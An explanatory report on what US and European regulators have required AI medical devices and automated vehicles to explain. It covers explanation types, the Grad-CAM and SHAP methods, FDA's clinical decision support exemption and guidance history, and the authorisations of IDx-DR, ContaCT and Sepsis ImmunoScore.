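# What regulators have required AI medical devices and automated vehicles to explain, and what follows for frontier models

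## What an explanation can be, and how devices and vehicles are approved

For about a decade, regulators have authorised medical devices and vehicles that run on artificial intelligence (AI). Some look for tumours in scans or estimate a patient's risk of disease, and others drive cars without a human driver. Most rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit a mathematical model to a large set of examples instead of writing out rules. The finished model may consist of millions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal why it gave a particular answer. When an authority approves such a product, does anyone have to explain how it reaches its decisions?

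Regulators usually require some kind of explanation for AI medical devices and automated vehicles. The maker may have to describe its tests to the regulator, tell doctors what data went into the model, or hand over recordings after a crash. Makers have seldom had to explain why the product made a particular decision. People call all of these things "explanation", and often fail to distinguish them when arguing about whether AI should be "explainable". The distinctions also matter for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time), because governments are now working out what the developers of these models should have to explain.

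### Five things called an explanation

One hospital product can illustrate most of them. Sepsis ImmunoScore, built by the US company Prenosis, estimates whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, or will develop it within 24 hours. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised it in an order dated April 2, 2024 (FDA, 2024).

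An output explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output in a particular case. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a republished copy of FDA's summary of its decision, includes a sample screen on which an imaginary patient scores 92 out of 100. Below the score is a list of measurements that raised it, including a breathing rate of 63 a minute and a systolic blood pressure of 77, and a shorter list of measurements that lowered it, such as the platelet count. A doctor who knows that the blood pressure cuff had slipped can discount the score. A person affected by the decision may also want such an account so that they can contest the decision. *What goes into an explanation?*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes this kind of explanation as one that clarifies the result of a specific decision in everyday language.

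Basis information lets a user check a recommendation. It covers the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and its tested performance, and it is the same for every patient. The ImmunoScore screen has a link, labelled "How does it work and what does it mean?", to an account of how Prenosis developed and tested the algorithm. A doctor can use this account to judge whether the tool suits the patient. For example, Prenosis did not evaluate the tool in anyone under 18 and has not validated it in intensive care. The account does not explain why this patient scored 92.

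Researchers, patients and hospitals deciding what to buy depend on the public summary that a regulator publishes about an authorised device. It is much shorter than the maker's confidential submission. Anyone can read in ImmunoScore's summary that Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients and tested it on 746 others, and can compare those numbers with a rival device's, but outsiders cannot check the patient data.

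The authority needs an argument that the product is safe enough. The most developed form of this argument is a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The official who reads it can refuse approval, ask for more tests or attach conditions. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association. Under the draft, a safety certifier should get at least the documents showing how the designer checked the system. At higher levels the certifier may also need the source code, the materials to repeat the tests, and details of where the training data came from.

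Finally, an event record is data that a system stores so that investigators can reconstruct its behaviour before and during an incident. Winfield and colleagues take the aircraft flight recorder as their model. *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's guidance on automated driving, quotes a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that vehicles store key data streams from before, during and after an accident. With such a record, an investigator can establish that the car detected a pedestrian and did not brake. Finding out why takes further analysis, which also depends on the record.

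The draft IEEE standard sets out separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. A vehicle could therefore reach a high level for investigators because it has an excellent recorder, yet explain nothing to its passengers. Calling a product "explainable" without naming the audience leaves out most of the information.

### Explainability and interpretability

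The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards that companies adopt voluntarily unless a law refers to them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) calls a system explainable if the particular people it is meant for can understand why it behaves as it does. The document also acknowledges that the field uses its terms inconsistently. An older ISO/IEC definition describes explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. That definition appears in the glossary of *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank. A screen listing the factors would probably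 meet the older definition, but under the newer one it also matters whether the intended reader understands the actual reasons.

Interpretability usually refers to the model itself. In a March 2025 draft of the specification, ISO/IEC define a model as intrinsically interpretable if its own structure or content holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A short decision tree would qualify because a person can follow it from question to question, but a model with millions of parameters usually would not, even if its maker published all of them. ISO/IEC call a model without this property an "opaque box", though "black box" is the more familiar term. When a model is opaque, people usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which they build by analysing the model after its training.

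The ISO/IEC draft also distinguishes a rationale from a justification, a distinction regulators could use more than they do. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification gives information sufficient to choose that decision, without claiming that the system relied on it. An explanation may express either. Suppose a sepsis tool displayed "high risk: lactate is raised" when the model had responded mainly to the patient's age. The display could pass as a justification, because raised lactate may be a good medical reason for concern. But it would be false as a rationale, and it would mislead an investigator who wanted to know how the tool would treat the next patient.

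### How post-hoc explanations work

For images, the common post-hoc explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay on the parts of the picture that most affected the model's output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one widely known method for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last such layer produces a coarse grid of numbers, high where its pattern occurs.

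1. Pick the output to explain, such as the score for "tumour".
2. For each grid, compute how much the score would change if the numbers in the grid rose slightly (the gradient), and average this over the grid. The average is the weight of that detector.
3. At each position, multiply every detector's number by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative totals to zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

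For example, two detectors might have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 (the numbers are invented). At a position where they register 4 and 3, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, and the map is warm there. Where they register 0 and 5, the total is −1, which the method sets to zero, so the map stays blank. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had only 14 by 14 positions. They compared their maps with those from an older, more direct method, which covers a patch of the image, runs the model again and measures how far the score falls. The maps looked very similar, and theirs took far less computation. They also acknowledged that a coarse map can locate the cat in a photograph and still leave it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". Omeiza and Kunze report that many visual explanations for automated vehicles derive from the same family of gradient methods.

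For a risk score, the usual post-hoc explanation divides the score among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the best-known version, called SHAP. Its central property is that the parts add up:

score = base value + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

The base value is the model's average output when nothing is known about the patient. Each input's contribution is the change in the expected output from learning that input. This change depends on which inputs are already known, so the method averages it over every order in which the inputs could be learned. Suppose a model has two inputs and a base value of 20. Knowing only the patient's lactate raises the expected score to 35, knowing only the blood pressure raises it to 30, and knowing both gives the actual score, 65.

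| Order of arrival | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then blood pressure | 35 − 20 = 15 | 65 − 35 = 30 |
| Blood pressure, then lactate | 65 − 30 = 35 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 20 |

The explanation is then 20 + 25 + 20 = 65. An input can also have a negative contribution and pull the score down.

ImmunoScore uses this method. The model's prediction is the sum of a base value, which is the mean risk score in the training data, and the contributions of the inputs. With 22 inputs there are more than four million combinations of known and unknown values, so the software estimates the contributions through 100 rounds of random sampling instead of evaluating every combination.

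The contributions always add up to the right total, which can make the method look more objective than it is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a small example in which the model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the starting point for comparison has both inputs at 0, each receives half the credit. If it has the first at 1 and the second at 0, the second receives all of it. The model and its output are the same in both cases, and neither answer is a mistake, because they use different comparisons. The ImmunoScore contributions therefore show a doctor how this patient differs from the average of the training patients, not what has changed since yesterday. They are also not causal. If lactate contributes 25 points, a drug that lowers lactate would not necessarily reduce the danger to the patient.

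Such methods can still reveal something that test results leave out. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, trained two neural networks on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 86.5% and 87.1%. A method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction showed that one network gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity, while the other gave noticeable weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first is less biased, since a model that ignores such traits can still treat groups unequally. They argue that a regulator who sees the difference knows what to ask. Researchers dispute whether post-hoc explanations are faithful to the model and whether they help the people who read them.

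### How a medical device reaches the market

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a maker has three main routes to market. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's standard clearance letters describe these earlier devices as ones sold before May 28, 1976, or later ones that FDA has reclassified and that do not need premarket approval. If the earlier device did not explain its outputs, the comparison gives FDA little reason to require the new one to.

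The De Novo route is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predecessor. A maker can apply directly or after FDA has rejected its claim of equivalence. If FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and may set special controls, which are requirements that every later device of that type must meet. Later makers can then use the 510(k) route, comparing their devices with the first one. By law FDA has 120 days to decide, but the ImmunoScore request took almost eleven months, from May 2023 to April 2024.

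Under the special controls in that order, the maker must test the software on representative patients and show that users can interpret the results correctly. The screen must come with the information needed to interpret the output, including a summary of the development data, the test results, and a description of inputs and outputs. All of this is basis information, and FDA did not list each input's contribution to an individual patient's score among the controls. Prenosis supplies it anyway, but a competitor could in principle enter the market without it.

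Premarket approval is the most demanding route and applies to the highest-risk class. The maker must show with its own evidence, normally clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective, not just that it is equivalent to one already on the market.

In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices apply for certification to a notified body rather than to a central agency like FDA. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to certify devices. It examines the maker's technical documentation and quality management, and issues a certificate if they meet the law's requirements. The maker may then attach the CE mark and sell the device throughout the Union. The maker therefore gives its fullest explanation of the product to a certifier that it pays and that public authorities supervise.

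### How a vehicle reaches the road

European countries, Japan and many others use type approval. Before sale, the maker submits a vehicle model to an authority, which has it tested against technical regulations and approves the type. The maker must then ensure that every vehicle it builds of that type matches the approved one. The authority can therefore withhold approval until the maker provides an explanation.

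In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes federal safety standards, and makers self-certify that their vehicles comply. No federal official approves an ordinary model before sale, but the agency can later test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. Federal regulators therefore might not ask a US maker detailed questions about an automated vehicle until something has gone wrong. States control the use of their roads, and some, including California, require a permit before a company may run cars without a driver.

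### Advice and action

Most medical AI gives advice to a person who can disagree with it. FDA requires the label of sepsis software to state that the output should not be the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. A doctor has at least a few minutes to look at the patient, read the list of contributing measurements and order another test. This review is a weaker safeguard in practice because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, which is known as automation bias. FDA named overreliance as one of the risks of this type of device.

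An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. It brakes or steers without a passenger reviewing the decision first, so an output explanation would come too late to change the manoeuvre. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations in the moment would help even drivers, and think it may be justifiable to choose a more powerful model so long as investigators can analyse it after an incident. Omeiza and Kunze, by contrast, hold that passengers should be able to demand an explanation of an undesired action as soon as it happens. They cite a user study comparing kinds of explanation, in which only people told why the car had not done something else made more positive comments about trusting automated vehicles afterwards than before. This finding does not show that explanations make the car safer, since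 passengers can trust an unsafe car. For safety, the most important explanations in driving are the argument the authority examines before the vehicle goes into service and the record investigators read after a crash.

Some medical devices and vehicles are exceptions. Some eye-screening software gives its result without a specialist looking at the image, and driver-assistance systems steer and brake while a human remains responsible for watching the road.

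## From 2016: US law exempts clinical software whose basis a clinician can review

The earliest of these requirements came from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 13, 2016, in which Congress excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. Clinical decision support software, which gives recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, is excluded only if a health professional can review the basis of its recommendations. Software excluded from the definition needs no authorisation from FDA, and the agency cannot attach special controls to it.

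A developer whose software fails this condition can still sell it as a device, which normally means taking one of FDA's routes to market. The provision doesn't require FDA to ask for an explanation on those routes, so explainability is a condition only for exemption from device regulation. A company with an accurate but opaque model can keep it opaque and accept regulation.

The idea grew out of an argument about who should answer for a doctor's mistakes. In the US, state medical boards oversee doctors, while FDA regulates products. The Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Coalition, a lobby group that dates from 2012, wanted FDA to leave "suitably transparent" software alone. It reasoned that if users can reach their own conclusions without relying on the software, any error is theirs and is a matter for the state boards (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*).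 FDA declined the proposal, and the coalition took it to Congress. The argument works only if the doctor can reach an independent conclusion, and most of the later disputes are about when a doctor can do so.

### The four criteria

The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*. To qualify, a developer must intend its software:

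1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type test, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals, such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
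4. to enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The exclusion of images and signals keeps much medical AI from qualifying for the exemption. Software that marks a suspicious nodule on a scan or finds an irregular rhythm in a heart trace remains a device, however fully its developer explains it. The boundary is not always obvious. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that advises patients or their families also remains a device, because Congress exempted only advice to professionals.

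The review criterion concerns what the developer intends. Congress did not require evidence that doctors read the explanation or use it to catch errors. It also did not create an application procedure, so each developer decides whether its own software is exempt, and FDA may later disagree.

Under the law, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can return an exempt function to regulation after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish the evidence with a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment. The Secretary must also consider whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation.

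### The drafts of 2017 and 2019

The statute does not define "basis", but FDA has interpreted the word in a series of nonbinding guidance documents. Developers may take another approach if it satisfies the statute, but they pay attention to the guidance because it indicates when FDA is likely to enforce the law.

FDA initially read the exemption strictly. Under its draft *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), a professional should be able to reach the same recommendation from publicly available sources, without relying primarily on the software. If a tool applies a published guideline, a doctor can look up the guideline and compare the patient's results with its thresholds. A doctor probably could not do this with a model that a company has fitted to private patient records. *FDA Backs Off From Regulating Certain Types of Health Software* (Brennan, 2017) presented the draft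 as a retreat by the agency. The CDS Coalition instead objected to "overregulation" in a 21-page letter to FDA, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDS Coalition*.

In a second draft, dated September 27, 2019, FDA dropped both demands. It now asked developers to describe the data behind the algorithm and to explain in plain language the logic or rationale the algorithm uses to produce a recommendation. The sources could include information that the developer itself had given to users. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) pointed out that machine-learning software could now qualify for the exemption.

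One of FDA's examples in that draft was a machine-learning algorithm that identifies hospital patients with type 1 diabetes who are at increased risk of heart problems after surgery. The algorithm is a device, and a focus of FDA's oversight, unless the developer explains its logic and inputs. FDA did not specify how a developer would explain the logic of an opaque model.

Under the draft, opaque software could also have gone without oversight where a mistake would do little harm. For example, a tool might suggest to a doctor which class of over-the-counter medicine would best relieve a patient's seasonal allergies, without disclosing its basis. FDA would have called this tool a device but did not intend to enforce the requirements, because the condition is not serious.

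### Automation bias and the final guidance of 2022

FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (September 28, 2022), was much narrower. FDA was mainly concerned with automation bias, which it said can lead a doctor to follow incorrect advice from software, or to do nothing because the software gave no prompt. FDA argued that doctors are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than a list of options, and that the bias grows when a decision is urgent because there is too little time to consider other information.

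FDA attached both concerns mainly to the third criterion, which requires the software to support or provide recommendations. It reasoned that software directs the professional and substitutes for their judgement if it gives one specific diagnosis or treatment or supports time-critical decisions, so neither kind could be exempt. FDA also counted a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which ruled out many predictive models because they usually produce a score or probability. Such software would still have been a device even if the developer had printed the complete formula beside the score.

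The FDA's final guidance also dropped the low-risk exception of 2019, as National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance* reports. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, various types of software that had seemed eligible for exemption no longer were.

FDA's point about urgency is hard to dispute, because an explanation does not help a doctor who has no time to read it. Its point about single answers is weaker, because a doctor with a week to decide can review the basis of one recommendation as easily as the basis of five, though a list may well prompt more thought.

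### Objections to the 2022 text

On February 6, 2023, the CDS Coalition petitioned FDA to withdraw the guidance, arguing that the agency was regulating clinical practice and exceeding the limits Congress had set. MedTech Dive reported that the coalition wanted FDA to accept that exempt software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment pathway, and that urgency does not automatically make software a device. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the coalition's lawyer, told Al-Faruque that companies had to choose between following the guidance and the statute.

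The wording of the law gives the coalition some support. Congress did not set a minimum number of options. It listed the possibility that professionals might lack a reasonable opportunity for review among the considerations for a formal order, which requires published evidence and public comment. FDA had used guidance instead. However, the fourth criterion already requires the developer to enable a professional to review the basis for the software's recommendations, and a professional with two minutes to act can hardly do that.

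Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition on different grounds. She argued that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*.

Clinicians had a stake in the rules as both users and developers of the software. Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson and the CDS Coalition Request FDA Rescind Final Decision* notes that the coalition's members include clinical societies and health care providers as well as developers. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) pointed out that many tools originate inside medical practices. It asked how FDA had considered small providers, and whether the developer of a tool that turned out to be a device would have to comply with every device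 regulation and pay user fees. The answer could determine whether a clinic kept using a risk calculator it had written itself.

Some organisations welcomed the clarity, according to MedTech Dive, including Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms that detect heart conditions from electrical recordings. Neither had much to lose, however, because the statute itself excludes the analysis of heart signals from the exemption, and FDA had already treated alarms for life-threatening conditions as devices in its 2019 draft.

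In June 2023 the coalition, still trying to get a reaction from FDA, wrote to its commissioner, Robert Califf, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in "FDA, Industry Coalition Still at Odds*. FDA changed the text in January 2026 under a different commissioner, Marty Makary, who said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not seek public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes that were more than minor.

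### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued the revised guidance on January 6, then deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions and published the corrected version on January 29.

FDA still holds that software giving a specific output or directive, such as a single recommendation, fails the third criterion. But it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA still considers this software a device, so its developer depends on a policy that a later commissioner could reverse without any change in the law.

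Under this policy, FDA would not oversee some risk scores. One of its examples predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would oversee the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, or if its inputs included genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, but it now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead of the third, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. This fits the statute better but does not give the coalition what it asked for. FDA's list of devices still includes software that detects sepsis from a patient's information and alerts a professional. Displaying the contributing measurements, as Sepsis ImmunoScore does, would not exempt such a tool.

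FDA kept its definition of automation bias and its claim that urgency makes the bias worse, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings. It removed its argument that a single answer encourages uncritical acceptance. FDA did not explain the deletion in the guidance, and doctors were presumably no less prone to the bias in 2026 than in 2022.

Commentators disagree about the size of the change. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, while Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* calls the change a significant relaxation. The four criteria and most of FDA's interpretation of them are unchanged, but the practical difference is large for developers of non-urgent risk scores.

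### What the developer should provide

To satisfy the review criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, including which professionals should use the software and for which patients;
- the required inputs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need;
- a summary of the general method, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning, in as much detail as suits the user;
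- a description of the data, so that a professional can judge whether they represent the patients at hand and whether the developer used separate data for development and validation;
- the results of the clinical studies that validated the software, including groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely;
- for the individual patient, relevant information and any knowns and unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

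Everything except the last item is basis information. FDA's recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. FDA does not ask for the code or the model's parameters.

In one respect, FDA now expects less than it did in 2022, when it recommended a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the software's recommendations. It now recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods. It also warns developers against overloading the user with information.

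### One tool, with and without its explanation

One of FDA's examples is software for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that makes breathing difficult. The software analyses a patient's age and average daily steps, and lists follow-up options for the doctor to consider, such as an office visit, a chest scan or a breathing test.

The software meets all four criteria, so it is not a device. It meets the first two because it does not read the scan itself and FDA accepts the step average as medical information. It meets the third because it gives a professional a list of options and leaves the choice open. For the fourth, the developer states who should use the software and for which patients, and the decision is not urgent. The doctor can see the age, the step average, the date of the measurement and how the software collects the data. A plain-language summary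 describes how the algorithm analyses the data. The screen also compares the patient with similar people in the database and shows limitations, such as days with no step count.

Now suppose the developer stops telling the doctor which inputs the software uses. The algorithm and its accuracy are unchanged, but a doctor who knows the patient spent last week in bed with a sprained ankle can no longer tell whether this affected the list. By FDA's reasoning, the software fails the fourth criterion and becomes a device.

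FDA describes a similar failure in software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarized its performance. The use is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the evidence. FDA still classes the software as a device because the developer did not adequately disclose the inputs, gave too little detail about the datasets and did not show which key variables influenced the recommendations.

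### Whether a doctor can check an opaque model this way

With a guideline-based tool, a description of the method is enough to check a single recommendation. Another of FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's information matches the criteria in the practice guidelines. A doctor can check each criterion and find where the software went wrong.

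An opaque model offers no such steps. Suppose its label correctly states that 90% of its recommendations for patients like this one are right. The doctor learns that about one in ten is wrong, but not whether this is one of them. The doctor can catch some errors by checking whether inputs are missing or the patient is unlike those in the data. For the rest, the doctor has to assess the patient independently and compare the results. If they disagree, nothing in the description of the method or the data shows which is right. The model may well have found something the doctor missed, and catching such things is the main reason to use it.

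The mammogram example suggests that FDA sees this gap, since identifying the key variables behind a recommendation comes close to explaining the output. FDA also considers that seeing how the logic was applied to the patient will help a professional understand the basis for the recommendation. The developer of an opaque model would probably have to provide this through a post-hoc explanation, such as a list of how much each input contributed, and such methods have limits. Trials would need to test whether these lists help doctors catch errors. Because guidance is not binding, a developer could argue that a good description of the method and data already satisfies the statute.

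Under the exemption, a doctor may be reading validation results that nobody outside the company has had to examine. A defender of the exemption could reply that doctors rely on many things they cannot check from first principles. For example, they rely on trials when they prescribe drugs whose mechanism is uncertain. But FDA examines those trials before it approves a drug.

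## From 2018: AI medical devices are authorised on test results

FDA reviews software as a device if it does not qualify for the clinician-review exemption, and it examines the maker's tests. The exemption does not cover software that reads medical images, and in 2018 FDA authorised two AI products of this kind. One screens for eye disease without a specialist, and the other alerts a stroke team to a scan. FDA authorised both through the De Novo route, so the special controls it wrote for each product apply to every later product of the same type. Special controls are law, unlike the guidance on clinical decision support, so they are the best evidence of what FDA believes a maker has to explain.

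### IDx-DR: screening without a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and patients may lose sight before they notice anything wrong. The Iowa company IDx built IDx-DR so that primary care clinics could screen for it. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's server. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the doctor learns either that the software has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye care professional, or that the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months. IDx-DR was the first device FDA authorised to give a screening decision that no clinician has to check against the image.

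FDA granted the request on April 11, 2018, three months after receiving it. The decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, relies mainly on one trial. At ten primary care sites, IDx enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. For part of the study, it sought out people with high blood sugar to find more cases. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received one four-hour training session, so the trial tested the product roughly as a clinic would use it. At the same visit, a professional photographer took wider images with a different camera and scanned the thickness of the retina. Three expert readers, who did not know the software's results, then graded the photographs on a standard severity scale and settled disagreements by majority vote.

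IDx could compare the software with the readers for 819 participants:

| | Readers found disease | Readers found no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The thresholds, fixed in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. IDx passed both, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%.

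The rows of the table show how often each result was right, which is what a patient needs to know. Of the 238 people with a positive result, 173 (73%) had the disease, so about one in four would have gone to a specialist unnecessarily. Of the 581 people with a negative result, 25 had the disease, or about one in 23. The missed cases were generally milder. The readers counted retinopathy as disease from level 35 on the severity scale, and the software detected everyone at level 43 or above.

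These chances depend on how common the disease is, and almost a quarter of the trial's participants had it. Suppose that only 10% of a clinic's diabetic patients have the disease (the figure is invented) and that the software performs as it did in the trial. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and the software flags 87 of them. It also flags 94 of the 900 who don't have it. A positive result is then right 48% of the time, while fewer than 2 in 100 negative results are wrong. A doctor can tell a patient these chances without knowing how the software works.

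The special controls for this device type are in section 886.1100 of the federal device regulations. eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the text in force in August 2026. The maker must:

- give FDA a full characterisation of the software's technical parameters, including its algorithms;
- measure sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, with confidence intervals, and assess how much the output varies with the user and the camera;
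- supply a training programme for taking good photographs, and test its effect on users;
- write a protocol describing how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- describe the images, outputs and test results in the labelling, with warnings about what the result does not cover.

None of these requires an output explanation. FDA receives an account of the algorithm, and the doctor receives basis information.

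IDx did tell FDA something about how the software reaches its result. According to the summary in Innolitics, the software can analyse specific disease features that are important to a retina specialist. This is some reason to expect it to respond to signs of disease rather than to incidental features of the photographs. But FDA did not list the design among its safeguards against false results. It listed clinical testing, software checks, control of later changes and, for missed cases, labelling.

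An output explanation, such as a heat map laid over the retinal photograph, would probably have done little for the intended user, a primary care doctor who cannot read such photographs. The eye specialist who receives a referred patient could read the heat map but will examine the eye anyway. The patients most at risk from an error are those with a false negative, and a heat map of disease would show little or nothing for them.

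### Stroke software that must not point

On February 13, 2018, two months before IDx-DR, FDA authorised Viz.AI's ContaCT. The software checks CT scans for a blockage in a large artery of the brain. The hospital takes these scans after injecting a dye into the patient's blood. If the software detects a possible blockage, it sends a message to a specialist's phone. The specialist can preview the scan there but has to look at the full images on a workstation before making any decision about care. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads the scan in the usual way.

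The decision summary in Innolitics' *ContaCT* describes the last step of the algorithm in terms anyone can follow. The software identifies the large vessels, measures how far the dye extends along them, and sends an alert if the length falls short of a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres. It could easily have told the specialist that the dye filled only 40 millimetres of the artery. But Viz.AI gives the user nothing from the algorithm beyond the notification. In this case the user gets no explanation even though the deciding rule is simple. (The product is now called Viz LVO, and a 2022 clearance in Innolitics describes a machine-learning algorithm that stays fixed in use.)

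FDA wrote this restriction into the definition of the device type, not into the special controls. Under FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), such software may not mark the scan or point the user to any particular place in it. A maker may still sell software that draws a box around a suspected blockage, but has to bring it to market under another device type or request a new one. FDA's definition of a related product, Innolitics' *Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions*, is stricter and excludes any information from the image analysis apart from triage and notification.

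FDA's order does not give its reason, but it lists among the device's risks that doctors might use the output to interpret the scan or to help make a diagnosis. A mark on the image would encourage this, because a box around an artery shows the specialist where the suspected problem is.

The restriction also reduced the evidence that FDA needed. A reader study measures whether doctors interpret the same images better with the software than without it. Viz.AI did not conduct one, because its product has no diagnostic output other than the notification. It tested the software alone on 300 scans from two sites, about half of them with a blockage, and found a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. It also compared timings in 44 cases where the software was right and the radiologist had recorded when the specialist was told. The software's message arrived after 7 minutes on average, compared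 with 59 minutes for the radiologist's, and came first in 42 cases.

Makers of triage software therefore have a reason to explain less, because if the software draws a box on the image, FDA could ask for a study of how doctors respond to it. FDA in effect treats marking a finding as a medical claim that needs its own evidence. This policy is defensible, because a mark changes where doctors look and might draw their attention away from a second problem elsewhere in the scan.

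The safety argument for ContaCT depends on the workflow. If the software misses a blockage, the radiologist still reads the scan at the normal time, and if it raises a false alarm, the specialist loses a few minutes. FDA concluded that a missed case posed no more risk than ordinary care. That conclusion holds only if nobody takes the absence of an alert as reassurance. FDA has since reminded health care providers by letter that such software is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

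Other types of image software are sold to describe or locate a finding, for example by drawing a box around it on the image. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* covers software that characterises a lesion and gives the user information about it. Carey's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software* reports that in June 2025 FDA moved software that detects, locates and characterises fractures, lesions and other findings from the highest-risk class to the middle one.

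### Sepsis ImmunoScore: an explanation the maker chose to give

When FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024, makers of risk scores already had methods, such as SHAP, for dividing a prediction among its inputs. The software uses a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of questions, such as whether the breathing rate is above a certain value, to sort a patient into a small group of similar training patients. The tree's estimate is the share of that group who had sepsis.

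Prenosis grew 1,000 trees, each from a different random sample of the training patients. At each branch, the procedure considered only 8 of the 22 inputs, chosen at random, so that the trees wouldn't all make the same mistakes. The model averages the trees' estimates and adjusts the result with a formula fitted to the training data. A person can follow one of these trees but not 1,000 at once, so Prenosis needs a post-hoc explanation if it wants to tell a doctor what drove the score.

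Twelve of the inputs are compulsory, according to the summary in Innolitics. The other ten include lactate, a standard blood test in suspected sepsis. If any of these ten is missing, the software estimates it from the rest. The score runs from 0 to 100, but according to the labelling, a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. To explain the scores, Prenosis sorts patients into four categories and reports how often patients in each had sepsis.

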